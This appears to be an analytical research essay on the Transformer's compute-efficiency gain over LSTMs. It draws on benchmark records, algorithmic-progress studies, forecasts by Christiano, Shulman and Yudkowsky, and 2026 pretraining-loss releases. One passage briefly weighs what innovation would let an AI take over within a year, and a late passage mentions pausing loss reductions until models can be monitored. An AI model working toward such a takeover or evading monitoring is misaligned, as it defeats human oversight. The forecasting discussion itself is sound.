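The estimated gain from the Transformer depends on the baseline as well as the compute budget. The LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments has no attention, so their figures include the gain from adding attention as well as from removing the recurrent network. An LSTM with attention would be a fairer baseline for Christiano's argument, but no published experiment compares one with the Transformer on language-model loss across a range of compute budgets.

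The baseline can even determine whether progress appears to continue. Gundlach and colleagues consider increasingly large Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts method. These models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x relative to ordinary Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) objects to counting such growth relative to LSTMs as a continuing improvement in algorithms. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because models get larger, the measured progress is about 39 per cent a year, even though nobody has improved the algorithm.

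The most useful baseline for the 2021 argument is the best alternative developers had in 2017, at the budgets they used then. Against that baseline, the evidence suggests a gain of perhaps 10x, though anything from 3x to 80x is defensible. The low end comes from single translation models and the bottom of Ho and colleagues' interval, and the high end from Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 2017. With the LSTM's exponent, gains in that range would cut reducible loss by 7 to 25 per cent. Christiano's threshold of 4x is near the bottom of the range, so the Transformer probably passes his test, but his first guess that it would not was more reasonable than the 100x figure made it look.

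Gains of several hundred times describe how much worse off developers would be today if they had kept using the LSTMs of 2017 without improving them. That may be a good measure of the Transformer's historical importance, but most of the gain came later, because nobody was training models large enough to benefit from it when the Transformer appeared.

The choice of figure matters for Shulman's sign, which required a discovery with a much bigger impact than the Transformer. A new method that immediately cut compute by 100x would qualify if the Transformer's gain was 10x, but not if it was 352x. If Yudkowsky means the larger figure when he says that nothing much bigger is needed, his claim still allows for a very large discovery.

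## Whether the Transformer's arrival broke the trend in loss

A large gain at equal compute may not show up on a graph of the best loss by date, because a new design has to beat the most carefully tuned version of the old one. Researchers were already competing for the lowest perplexity on several public benchmarks when the Transformer arrived, so their results show how much it lowered the record.

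### Perplexity records from 2016 to 2019

The best-known benchmarks differ greatly in size. Penn Treebank has about 900,000 words of training text from the Wall Street Journal. WikiText-103, which dates only from 2016, has about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, and the One Billion Word benchmark has 768 million words in separate sentences. Competitors normally train only on the benchmark's own text. They report perplexity per word, which is much higher than perplexity per token.

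*An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018) and *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) list their own results beside earlier ones. The table combines these results with later records from *Transformer-XL* (2019), which lets a Transformer carry information from one passage to the next, and *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019).

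| Date | Design | WikiText-103 | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | LSTM | – | 30.0 |
| 2016 | Ensemble of more than ten models, mostly LSTMs | – | 23.7 |
| 2016 | LSTM with a cache of recent words | 40.8 | – |
| 2016 | Convolutional network | 37.2 | – |
| 2017 | LSTM with mixture of experts | – | 28.0 |
| Early 2018 | QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM | 33.0 | – |
| Early 2018 | LSTM with extra memory | 29.2 | – |
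| September 2018 | **First Transformer** (Baevski and Auli) | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| June 2019 | Modified Transformer-XL | 17.4 | – |

On WikiText-103, the first Transformer lowered the loss (the log-perplexity) by 13 per cent. On One Billion Word, its loss was 6 per cent lower than the best single model's, but less than 1 per cent lower than the ensemble's. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that One Billion Word consists of separate sentences, so a model gets no benefit from attending to distant text.

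The Transformer's arrival had little effect on Penn Treebank results. Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 54.5, a record only among models without an extra finetuning stage. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) used Transformer-XL for WikiText-103 but still used an LSTM for Penn Treebank. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) still treated an LSTM from 2018 as the model to beat on smaller datasets.

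The largest drop came on enwik8, 100 million characters of Wikipedia, where researchers report loss directly in bits per character. Merity and colleagues' LSTM reached 1.232 in March 2018. Ten months later Transformer-XL reached 0.99, 20 per cent lower. Loss therefore dropped sharply in 2018 on enwik8 and WikiText-103 but barely changed on Penn Treebank.

Only part of the drop on WikiText-103 came from the Transformer. Baevski and Auli also trained a version with ordinary word representations, which scored 24.9. Adaptive representations, which use long lists of numbers for common words and short ones for rare words, lowered this to 20.5. Longer passages, which provide more earlier text for scoring each word, lowered it to 18.7. The plain version accounts for about a third of the total improvement in loss over the previous record, which scored 29.2. That share probably understates the Transformer's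 contribution, because memory limits handicapped the plain version and attention is particularly good at using long passages.

Baevski and Auli also used more compute. They trained their record model for 67 hours on eight chips, while Merity and colleagues trained their QRNN for 12 hours on one chip of the same generation. The record model therefore took 45 times as much chip time.

On WikiText-103, the Transformer produced a sudden drop in the record loss, which then went back to falling at roughly its old pace. The loss fell by about 0.19 a year between late 2016 and early 2018, by 0.45 in the next half year, and by only 0.07 in the nine months after that. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* evaluated a late-2019 Transformer that looks up similar passages in its training text and reported a perplexity of 14.5, which puts the average decline since September 2018 at about 0.2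 a year.

### The trend across 200 evaluations

Ho and colleagues looked for a break in their larger set of results, covering 2012 to 2023, from WikiText-103, Penn Treebank and the small WikiText-2. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which is the 2.8x a year that Gundlach and colleagues quote. The 90 per cent interval is about 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year.

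Ho and colleagues tested for a change of rate by letting progress differ before and after a chosen date, using the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every date, but only slightly except for 2017, where the difference was "very pronounced". The timing does not fit the Transformer's arrival in the data. The first Transformer in the table appeared in September 2018, so a break caused by Transformers should be at least as clear when the dividing line is the start of 2018. Data from before 2017 are also sparse, and testing five dates gives five chances to find a difference by luck. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, though they warned that their method could miss a smaller one.

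In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the Transformers. The halving time for the remaining models was 8.8 months, close to the figure for all models. However, the 95 per cent interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether progress would have continued at the same pace without the Transformer.

Ho and colleagues also divide the improvement between pairs of models among its causes. They attribute 83 per cent of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to Baevski and Auli's Transformer to the increase in parameters, and only 18 per cent to better algorithms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate and so cannot show a sudden gain from the Transformer. Their separate estimate of the Transformer's gain rose from 7.2x in the first version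 of their paper to 9.6x in the final one.

### Whitfill's correction

The estimate of the average rate may be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with the best algorithms also train on the most text, the analysis will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to the text, and estimates of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimates will be too high if those developers instead use less text because their algorithms let them compete with less.

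Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data, with true progress set at 45 per cent a year. Estimated progress was 16.5 per cent a year when the correlation between better algorithms and larger datasets was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact estimates depend on how much he let algorithms vary within a year.

He also offers a first estimate of the bias. The analysis calculates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by the scaling exponent for data, so an exponent that is too low makes progress look too fast. Ho and colleagues' exponent is about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold algorithms fixed give about 0.37. Whitfill concludes that the analysis may overstate progress about ninefold, but stresses that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. If taken at face value, this correction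 would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years.

A ninefold correction is almost certainly too large, because the experimental exponent describes reducible loss and Ho and colleagues' exponent describes total loss. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, limited data contributes about 0.16 to Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, so their data exponent of 0.28 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.28 × 0.16/1.94, or 0.02, for total loss. An exponent of 0.04 can therefore arise without selection bias. Leaving out irreducible loss shrinks both the exponent and the estimated benefit of a year of progress in about the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes. Ho and colleagues found that including irreducible loss made no difference to their halving times.

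They also made a more direct check that needs no exponent, comparing the compute used to train models that reached similar losses at different dates. They found halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. These comparisons cover only a few models from about 2020 onwards, but they suggest the true rate is slower than 2.8x a year and much faster than Whitfill's correction implies.

For the Transformer, the direction of the bias matters more than its average size. Early adopters of the Transformer were often training the largest models, so the analysis would count part of the Transformer's gain as an effect of scale, which could hide a real break in the trend.

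### The change in slope

In a 2025 argument with Thane Ruthenis, Thomas Kwa said that a chart of Ho and colleagues' data showed "basically no discontinuity" when Transformers arrived. If one fits a line to the loss of the best LSTMs up to 2016, he said, the slope afterwards changes by less than a factor of two. He thought even that difference might come from a change in how the chart's data were measured. For comparison, he estimated that an innovation leading to an AI takeover within a year, after eight years of little progress, would require about an eightfold change. He gave even odds that another big architectural innovation would change only the slope.

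Ruthenis replies that designs can change abruptly while performance stays smooth. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers from the loss graph that the Transformer was a small change to the LSTM, but it doesn't support the expectation that loss will drop sharply. He also suggests that new approaches take over once they are marginally better. That fits Penn Treebank fairly well, but not WikiText-103, where the first Transformer beat the previous record by a wide margin.

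Kwa estimates that the Transformer at most doubled the rate at which loss falls. This is a better argument against a takeover within a year than against a break in the loss trend, because loss falling twice as fast for several years can have a larger total effect than a large one-off step. But the estimate comes from a noisy chart, and the rate may not have changed at all.

### Measuring jumps in years

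Shulman relied in 2021 on data from AI Impacts, which has also studied jumps in many kinds of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) uses a measure that applies to any technology: how many years early an advance arrived compared with the previous trend. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new development takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly falls outside it.

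Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. Only 12 had a large jump that was also robust. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, caused all of these jumps. The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are upper limits for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that perhaps 4 technologies in 50 would show a large and robust jump, and suggests that even this may be too many.

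Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet cut the share of mislabelled images in the ImageNet contest from at least 25 per cent to 16.4 per cent, but AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it less than ten years ahead of the trend, based on only two earlier years of data. AlexNet still started the deep learning boom, so a new method can matter a great deal without causing a ten-year jump.

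The same calculation gives very different results for the Transformer on different benchmarks:

- **WikiText-103:** At the pace of late 2016 to early 2018, Baevski and Auli's result was worth about 2.3 years of progress. It took half a year, so it came nearly two years early.
- **One Billion Word:** Their result was about a year ahead of the trend for single models. It was no advance on the trend if the ensemble counts.
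- **enwik8:** The best networks that Merity and colleagues list reached 1.27 bits per character in 2016 and 1.245 in 2017. At that pace, the fall to 0.99 was worth about ten years, which is close to the threshold. But another network from 2016 scored only 1.34, and a trend starting there would make the same fall worth less than four years.

The enwik8 figure also combines gains from more than one Transformer, since others had already done well on character-level text in 2018. None of these trends is long or clear enough for a jump to count as robust. The Transformer falls well short of the threshold on the two word-level benchmarks, and its result on enwik8 depends on where the trend begins.

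The field also moves so fast that almost no discovery could meet a ten-year standard. To be ten years early on WikiText-103, the first Transformer would have needed a perplexity below 4 instead of 18.7. The standard resembles Shulman's phrase about "10 year gains in 1".

The method can also miss a change in the rate of progress. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 a year afterwards, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years when it treated the whole history as one linear trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She also found far fewer jumps in measures of overall performance than in product features such as ship size. Loss is closer to a measure of performance, which supports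 Shulman's expectation that it will be fairly smooth.

### Why the break was muted

The trend was already steep when the Transformer arrived. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. Together, these multiplied effective compute by about 14 each year. A discovery equivalent to 10 times the compute would therefore provide less than a year of ordinary progress, even if every developer adopted it on the same day. A discovery ten years ahead of the combined trend would have to be equivalent to about 300 billion times the compute.

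Adoption also took time. Baevski and Auli's result came fifteen months after the Transformer's debut in translation, and recurrent networks kept setting records in between. Merity and colleagues had evidence that a well-tuned LSTM could beat more complicated designs, and they could use techniques developed over several years to keep a network from memorising its training text. These techniques matter most when text is scarce, which helps explain why LSTMs lasted so long on Penn Treebank. In June 2019, *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* still lowered an LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-2 by 1.7 points without changing its architecture. Two of the three benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data are small, so their average gives a lot of weight to text on which the Transformer had little advantage.

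Because the training text was fixed, the benchmark also hid any gain that grows with scale. Baevski and Auli's training schedule implies that their model went through WikiText-103 about 180 times, compared with 14 times for the QRNN. More compute allowed a larger model or more passes over the same text, but not more text. The benchmark was therefore a poor test of what a Transformer could do with 100 times as much text, compute and parameters. By the time developers were training on much larger collections of web pages, few were training large LSTMs for comparison.

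The Transformer may have caused some of the growth in compute. Ho and colleagues' simplified chart shows training compute rising unusually fast around 2018 and 2019 before returning to its earlier rate. Kwa suggested that Transformers made better use of the extra compute and so encouraged people to invest more. If he is right, the Transformer lowered loss by more than the benchmark records indicate, but much of that extra reduction came from larger training runs, which do not count towards Shulman's sign.

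## Whether any idea since 2017 has matched it

Christiano said in 2021 that he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea helped more than quadrupling compute. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, he added that his surprise would depend on how crowded the field was and how fast it was already improving. Language-model loss is a good test case on both counts. Many well-funded teams have tried to lower it since 2021, and by most estimates software was already improving by 2x to 3x a year, so a single 4x idea would exceed a year of progress by the whole field.

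A possible counterexample appeared within three months, when DeepMind announced RETRO in December 2021. RETRO is a Transformer that searches a database of two trillion tokens for passages similar to the one it is reading and uses them to predict what comes next. With 7 billion parameters it performed about as well as GPT-3, and DeepMind estimated that it saved more than 10x in training compute. Christiano was not surprised. He accepted that this might technically be a 10x gain under his test, but expected it to help much less on real tasks, where people usually give the model the relevant text anyway. Other readers noticed that the database held near-copies of some of the test text, and that the gain looked modest on text with fewer copies. Finding a copy lowers the loss without making the model better at predicting new text, so RETRO is weak evidence against the forecast.

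### Small changes and how they combine

Most improvements to the Transformer have been much smaller than the gain from the Transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one modern feature at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the signal before each layer, not after it | 1.87x |
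| AdamW, the standard optimiser, in place of the older SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encodings, which mark where each token stands | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 1.09x |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05x |

All of these came out before Christiano made his forecast, so the table shows the usual size of an improvement but doesn't directly test the forecast.

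The gains also overlap. In this study, the modern Transformer differs from the early one in its activation function, normalization, position encodings and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains from these four changes gives 3.55x, but the modern design was only 1.33x more efficient. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying gives 21.7x, compared with the measured 7.9x. Replacing the LSTM accounts for a factor of about 6 in both figures, so the four smaller changes overlapped heavily with one another but very little with the switch to the Transformer.

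Removing one feature from a network exaggerates how much that feature contributed if the other features were chosen to work with it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it.

The amount of overlap is uncertain, however. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to many runs, and a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7x. If ten gains of 1.3x overlapped to the same degree, their combined gain would fall from 13.8x to about 1.8x by the first measurement and 7.8x by the second. Such overlap weakens the case that many modest gains can add up to a sharp drop, at least when researchers measure each gain separately. When they measure each gain on top of the last, the results already account for the overlap.

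Josephson and his team combined three changes in a model of 165 million parameters and got a gain of about 3.5x. One was FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by using the chip's memory better. It leaves the number of arithmetic operations unchanged, so part of the gain is in speed.

### Dividing compute between model and text

The strongest candidate since the forecast is a correction to the advice on how to split a training budget between model size and text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula gives 2.8 times for the model and 3.5 times for the text. Later researchers traced the 2020 error to the use of small models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a fixed warm-up, the opening stretch of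 training in which the learning rate rises.

Following the older, mistaken advice wastes a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the waste by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is correct. Their result works out to a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The 3.7x in their history of algorithmic progress is the value at 1.3×10^22 operations. By this calculation, the correction exceeds 4x for runs somewhat larger than that.

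But not all developers had followed the 2020 advice exactly, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. DeepMind trained Gopher with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text, while the 2020 advice would have called for more than 700 billion parameters with the same compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about 4 times less compute. The saving is only about 2 times by Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit. The gain developers actually obtained was therefore near Christiano's threshold, and probably below it.

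It is also debatable whether this was a clever idea in his sense, meaning one that took little work to find, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to reach it. They also published only six months after his forecast of what would be surprising in a few years.

### Mixture of experts and tokenizers

In a mixture-of-experts network, a small router sends each token to only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus a separate one that every token passes through.

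Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts themselves. They reviewed earlier studies, some of which found gains well under 2x, and settled on an estimate of 2x at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this is too low. It cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute, one estimating 7x at 10^22 operations and the other 20x at 10^20. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain comes from the study with a hundred times less compute. If either is roughly right, though, mixture of experts has passed 4x.

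Even if mixture of experts now gives a 7x gain, that would not make it a new idea worth 4x. Google researchers had added experts to LSTMs by 2017, before the Transformer, and Christiano said in 2021 that he would not count mixture of experts as a surprise because its effect was too small. If better routing, smaller and more numerous experts, and larger budgets have since raised the gain to 7x, it grew as he expects, through a lot of work by many people. On a loss graph, such a gain would be spread over several years of models.

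Josephson reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He attributes the saving to a combination of mixture of experts, a compressed form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. This elevenfold difference is in chip time between two models trained on different text, so it is not a compute-equivalent gain in loss.

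Tokenizers have contributed little. Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of up to 1.68x but exclude it from their totals because it is too uncertain. That figure probably comes from an unrealistic comparison, in which the worse tokenizer was built from English text but used on several languages. A recent tokenizer compresses text only 0 to 15 per cent better than the one GPT-2 used in 2019.

### Muon and newer architectures

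The optimiser turns each batch of errors into adjustments to the network's parameters. AdamW sets the size of the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at a time and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of three leading Chinese models, Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, used Muon to train them, so the method evidently works in very large runs.

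Estimates of Muon's gain in compute efficiency range from 1.1x to about 2x. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimiser at several model sizes, reports that it reached any given loss using 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's compute, and that the saving grew slightly with model size. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) puts the gain at 1.55x, and at 2.01x for a refined version, MuonMD. The fitted exponents were nearly identical for all three optimisers, at about 0.05 for total loss, so a better optimiser lowers the line of loss against compute without making it steeper. With that exponent, doubling efficiency lowers total loss by about 3 per cent, which agrees with the 2 to 4 per cent that *Muon* reports at equal compute.

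The most careful comparison gives the smallest speedups. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained with roughly 2×10^18 to 10^21 operations. They tuned every optimiser separately, because the best settings for one can be poor for another. Many earlier papers had claimed speedups of 2x, but Wen and colleagues doubled the speed of a common AdamW baseline just by correcting its learning rate. Against a well-tuned baseline, the best speedup fell from 1.4x for the smallest models to 1.1x for the largest, which they trained on eight times the usual amount of text.

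If the gain keeps shrinking as models grow, it would almost vanish at the scale of leading models. But 1.2 billion parameters is far below that scale, and poor settings could explain some of the decline. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) notes evidence that an optimiser's advantage can disappear when researchers scale up its settings incorrectly. The result also depends on whether optimisers are compared at equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons at equal data, but AdamW led on language models at equal training time because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the time. Wen and colleagues cite work that cut this overhead to less than 10 per cent, but none of these results comes near 4x.

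Some researchers have tried to replace attention itself. State-space models such as Mamba, published in 2023, carry a running state through the text, as the LSTM did, but can be trained in parallel. Mamba's main advantage was that it processed long texts with less compute. On loss, it roughly matched a strong Transformer recipe at up to about a billion parameters, a gain of about 1x. Kimi Linear, a 2025 design, mixes ordinary attention with a form that takes less compute. Its ordinary counterpart needed about 1.16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. These designs may greatly reduce costs, but gains of this size would not be visible on a graph of loss by date.

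### Byrnes's accounting

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the Transformer made a huge difference. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to perhaps 10x, or about 30 per cent a year. His rough breakdown is 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for everything they left out. He doesn't count the correction to the balance between model size and training text, which he regards as part of using a Transformer properly.

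Byrnes thinks the rest of the progress came partly from better data, which improved benchmark scores a lot but perplexity less. New forms of attention made long inputs practical, which he considers important but can't quantify. Engineers also made better use of chips, but that gain is limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time. Byrnes says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model. He raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x after readers criticised the first version.

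One critic objected that Byrnes relied on a study of about six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, including Muon and many of DeepSeek's techniques. One of the study's authors replied that it covers only 2012 to 2023 and deliberately leaves out later techniques. The same critic disputed an early estimate that engineering had produced gains of up to 20x. Large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used between 30 and 55 per cent of their chips' theoretical capacity, a range of less than 2x. Byrnes accepted the data but said that engineers have to keep working just to hold that share steady as the number of chips grows. Another reader said that small experiments could miss most of the benefit of some algorithms, in which case 10x is too low.

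Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs $73. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this reduction could come from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data.

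He chose those numbers so that they would multiply to 600. Only the hardware figure is based on a separate estimate, so 10x from algorithms and 4x from data would fit equally well. Nanochat still provides a useful limit, because all the improvements in seven years, excluding hardware, come to about 100x, or 1.9x a year. The test uses benchmarks and a small model, so it would miss gains that appear only in loss or only in large models.

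The NanoGPT speedrun, the public training contest, shows individual improvements in more detail. One of Byrnes's readers fitted a curve to the record times. The curve implies that the first twelve records made training about 7 times faster, an average of 1.2x each, and that it took about 32 more to double the speed again, or roughly 2 per cent each. The largest break in the trend came at the twelfth record, when contestants adopted a more flexible implementation of attention. One record gained 9 per cent just from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library. No single record made training close to 4 times faster, although contestants were free to try any idea that works in a small model.

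Christiano's forecast has therefore held for published pretraining ideas. RETRO passes his threshold only with the help of copied text, the correction to model size and data is at or below it, and mixture of experts, if it passes, does so only after many people improved an old idea. No idea published since 2017 has clearly matched the Transformer's initial gain, which is reasonably estimated at about 10x. Yudkowsky had expected more gains that large, so this is evidence against his view of how often they occur, but it doesn't show how far loss would fall if another one came.

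### Ideas that pay only at scale

Researchers may have overlooked a large gain because they usually try ideas in small models first. Suppose a new design has a scaling exponent 10 per cent higher than the old one, and the two perform equally at 10^19 operations. In a test at 10^17 operations, the new design would need about 1.5 times as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss, and most researchers would drop it. At 10^27 operations, the old design would need more than five times as much compute as the new one.

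The correction to model size and data is a real case of this kind. Forethought notes that the two sets of advice are about equally good at 10^20 operations, so nobody could have found the difference without larger runs. Byrnes adds that finding it required many such runs, which were expensive. Josephson offers another example, multi-query attention, which saves memory. It seemed of little use in 2019 because researchers tested it on models too small to run short of memory, and it became common once models grew. But it does nothing to lower loss, so it shows only that a practical benefit can go unnoticed in small tests.

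Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, that researchers can extrapolate from a series of small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though only a few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects that academics would miss. Both points suggest that leading companies are less likely than academics to overlook such an idea. Small tests can also overstate an idea's benefit, as with the optimisers whose gains shrank in larger models.

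Forethought argues that if gains did not depend on scale, researchers would be drawing on a single pool of ideas, and the past rate of discovery would be a fair guide to the future. If most gains depend on scale, each increase in compute opens a new pool, and past rates mislead, partly because some of the measured progress depended on larger compute budgets. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at that slower rate comes from the Transformer.

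The ideas that become useful between 10^27 and 10^32 operations may also be more numerous or more powerful than those that worked at smaller scales, and no record of past progress can rule this out. This is a good reason for caution in extrapolating from the small gains since 2017, but it is not evidence that a large gain is coming. The numbers behind the argument are also unstable. Gundlach and colleagues put total progress at 6,930x in the abstract for a 2026 conference and at 3,360x in their later text.

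Forethought also argues that as budgets grow, an idea whose benefit depends on scale becomes easier to notice, which weakens the case for a long-hidden discovery. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Gwern argued that unused compute builds up while a better method goes undiscovered. The growth in compute also makes the method harder to miss, provided someone tries it in a large enough run.

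### What the laboratories keep to themselves

Leading companies no longer publish most of their methods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading company finds improvements of about 1.2x regularly, 2x sometimes, and about 10x occasionally. If a single pretraining idea produced any of the 10x improvements, Christiano's forecast was wrong and outsiders would not know.

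Amodei's description is too loose to settle this. He was discussing the cost of reaching a given score on coding tasks, he included ways of running models more efficiently on their hardware, and he guessed that the overall rate was about 4x a year. Byrnes doubts that a rate near that high could have lasted seven years, and suspects some double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, see the share of capacity it uses fall from 60 to 40 per cent, and then restore it to 60. Engineers could call that a 1.5x gain, but anyone tracking the growth in chips has already counted it.

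Comparing finished models cannot identify the hidden ideas either. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. Unpublished algorithms at DeepMind might explain this. Byrnes answered that the data might equally explain it, since Gopher's training collection held about 20 times as much text from books.

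The best evidence that secret gains were modest comes from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta described its methods in detail, and they were conservative, without even mixture of experts. In 2024 the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argued that the model nevertheless came close to the best closed models with a similar amount of compute, so their developers could not have had unpublished improvements worth very much. A secret tenfold efficiency gain would have put them visibly ahead, unless they had used it to cut training costs. But the argument covers only models on sale in 2024, and developers may have found larger gains since.

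## Why pretraining loss fell faster in 2026

Developers seldom publish the loss of their leading models, so until late 2026 outsiders could only guess how much undisclosed improvements had lowered it. On 22 November, OpenAI released loss figures for its base models, before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki published them to support a proposal that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better, and he accepted that competitors would learn where OpenAI stands. Anthropic released its figures on 4 December. OpenAI's loss fell abruptly in 2026, while Anthropic's had been falling fairly steadily for three years.

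### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same collection of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, repeats many of the values from both companies' charts. The main points on OpenAI's chart follow.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | about 0.99 |
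| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Loss barely moved for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. Mowshowitz thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The first gains were small, and GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, so most of the year's fall came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

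The 13 models probably represent fewer than 13 separate attempts to lower the loss. The reasoning model o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on one base model or on slightly updated versions of it. If so, plotting that base at three dates flattens the line and may understate the progress of OpenAI's research.

### How large the speed-up was

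Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. At that point, the yearly fall in loss increases from 0.022 to 0.156. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. The published results are consistent with this. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 below that of GPT-4.5, the lowest point before the break, and a drop of that size would have taken 5.2 years at the old rate. Measured from the usual 2025 level of about 0.90, the drop equals more than six years of progress at the old rate. The unreleased model's loss is lower still, by the equivalent of another 1.3 years.

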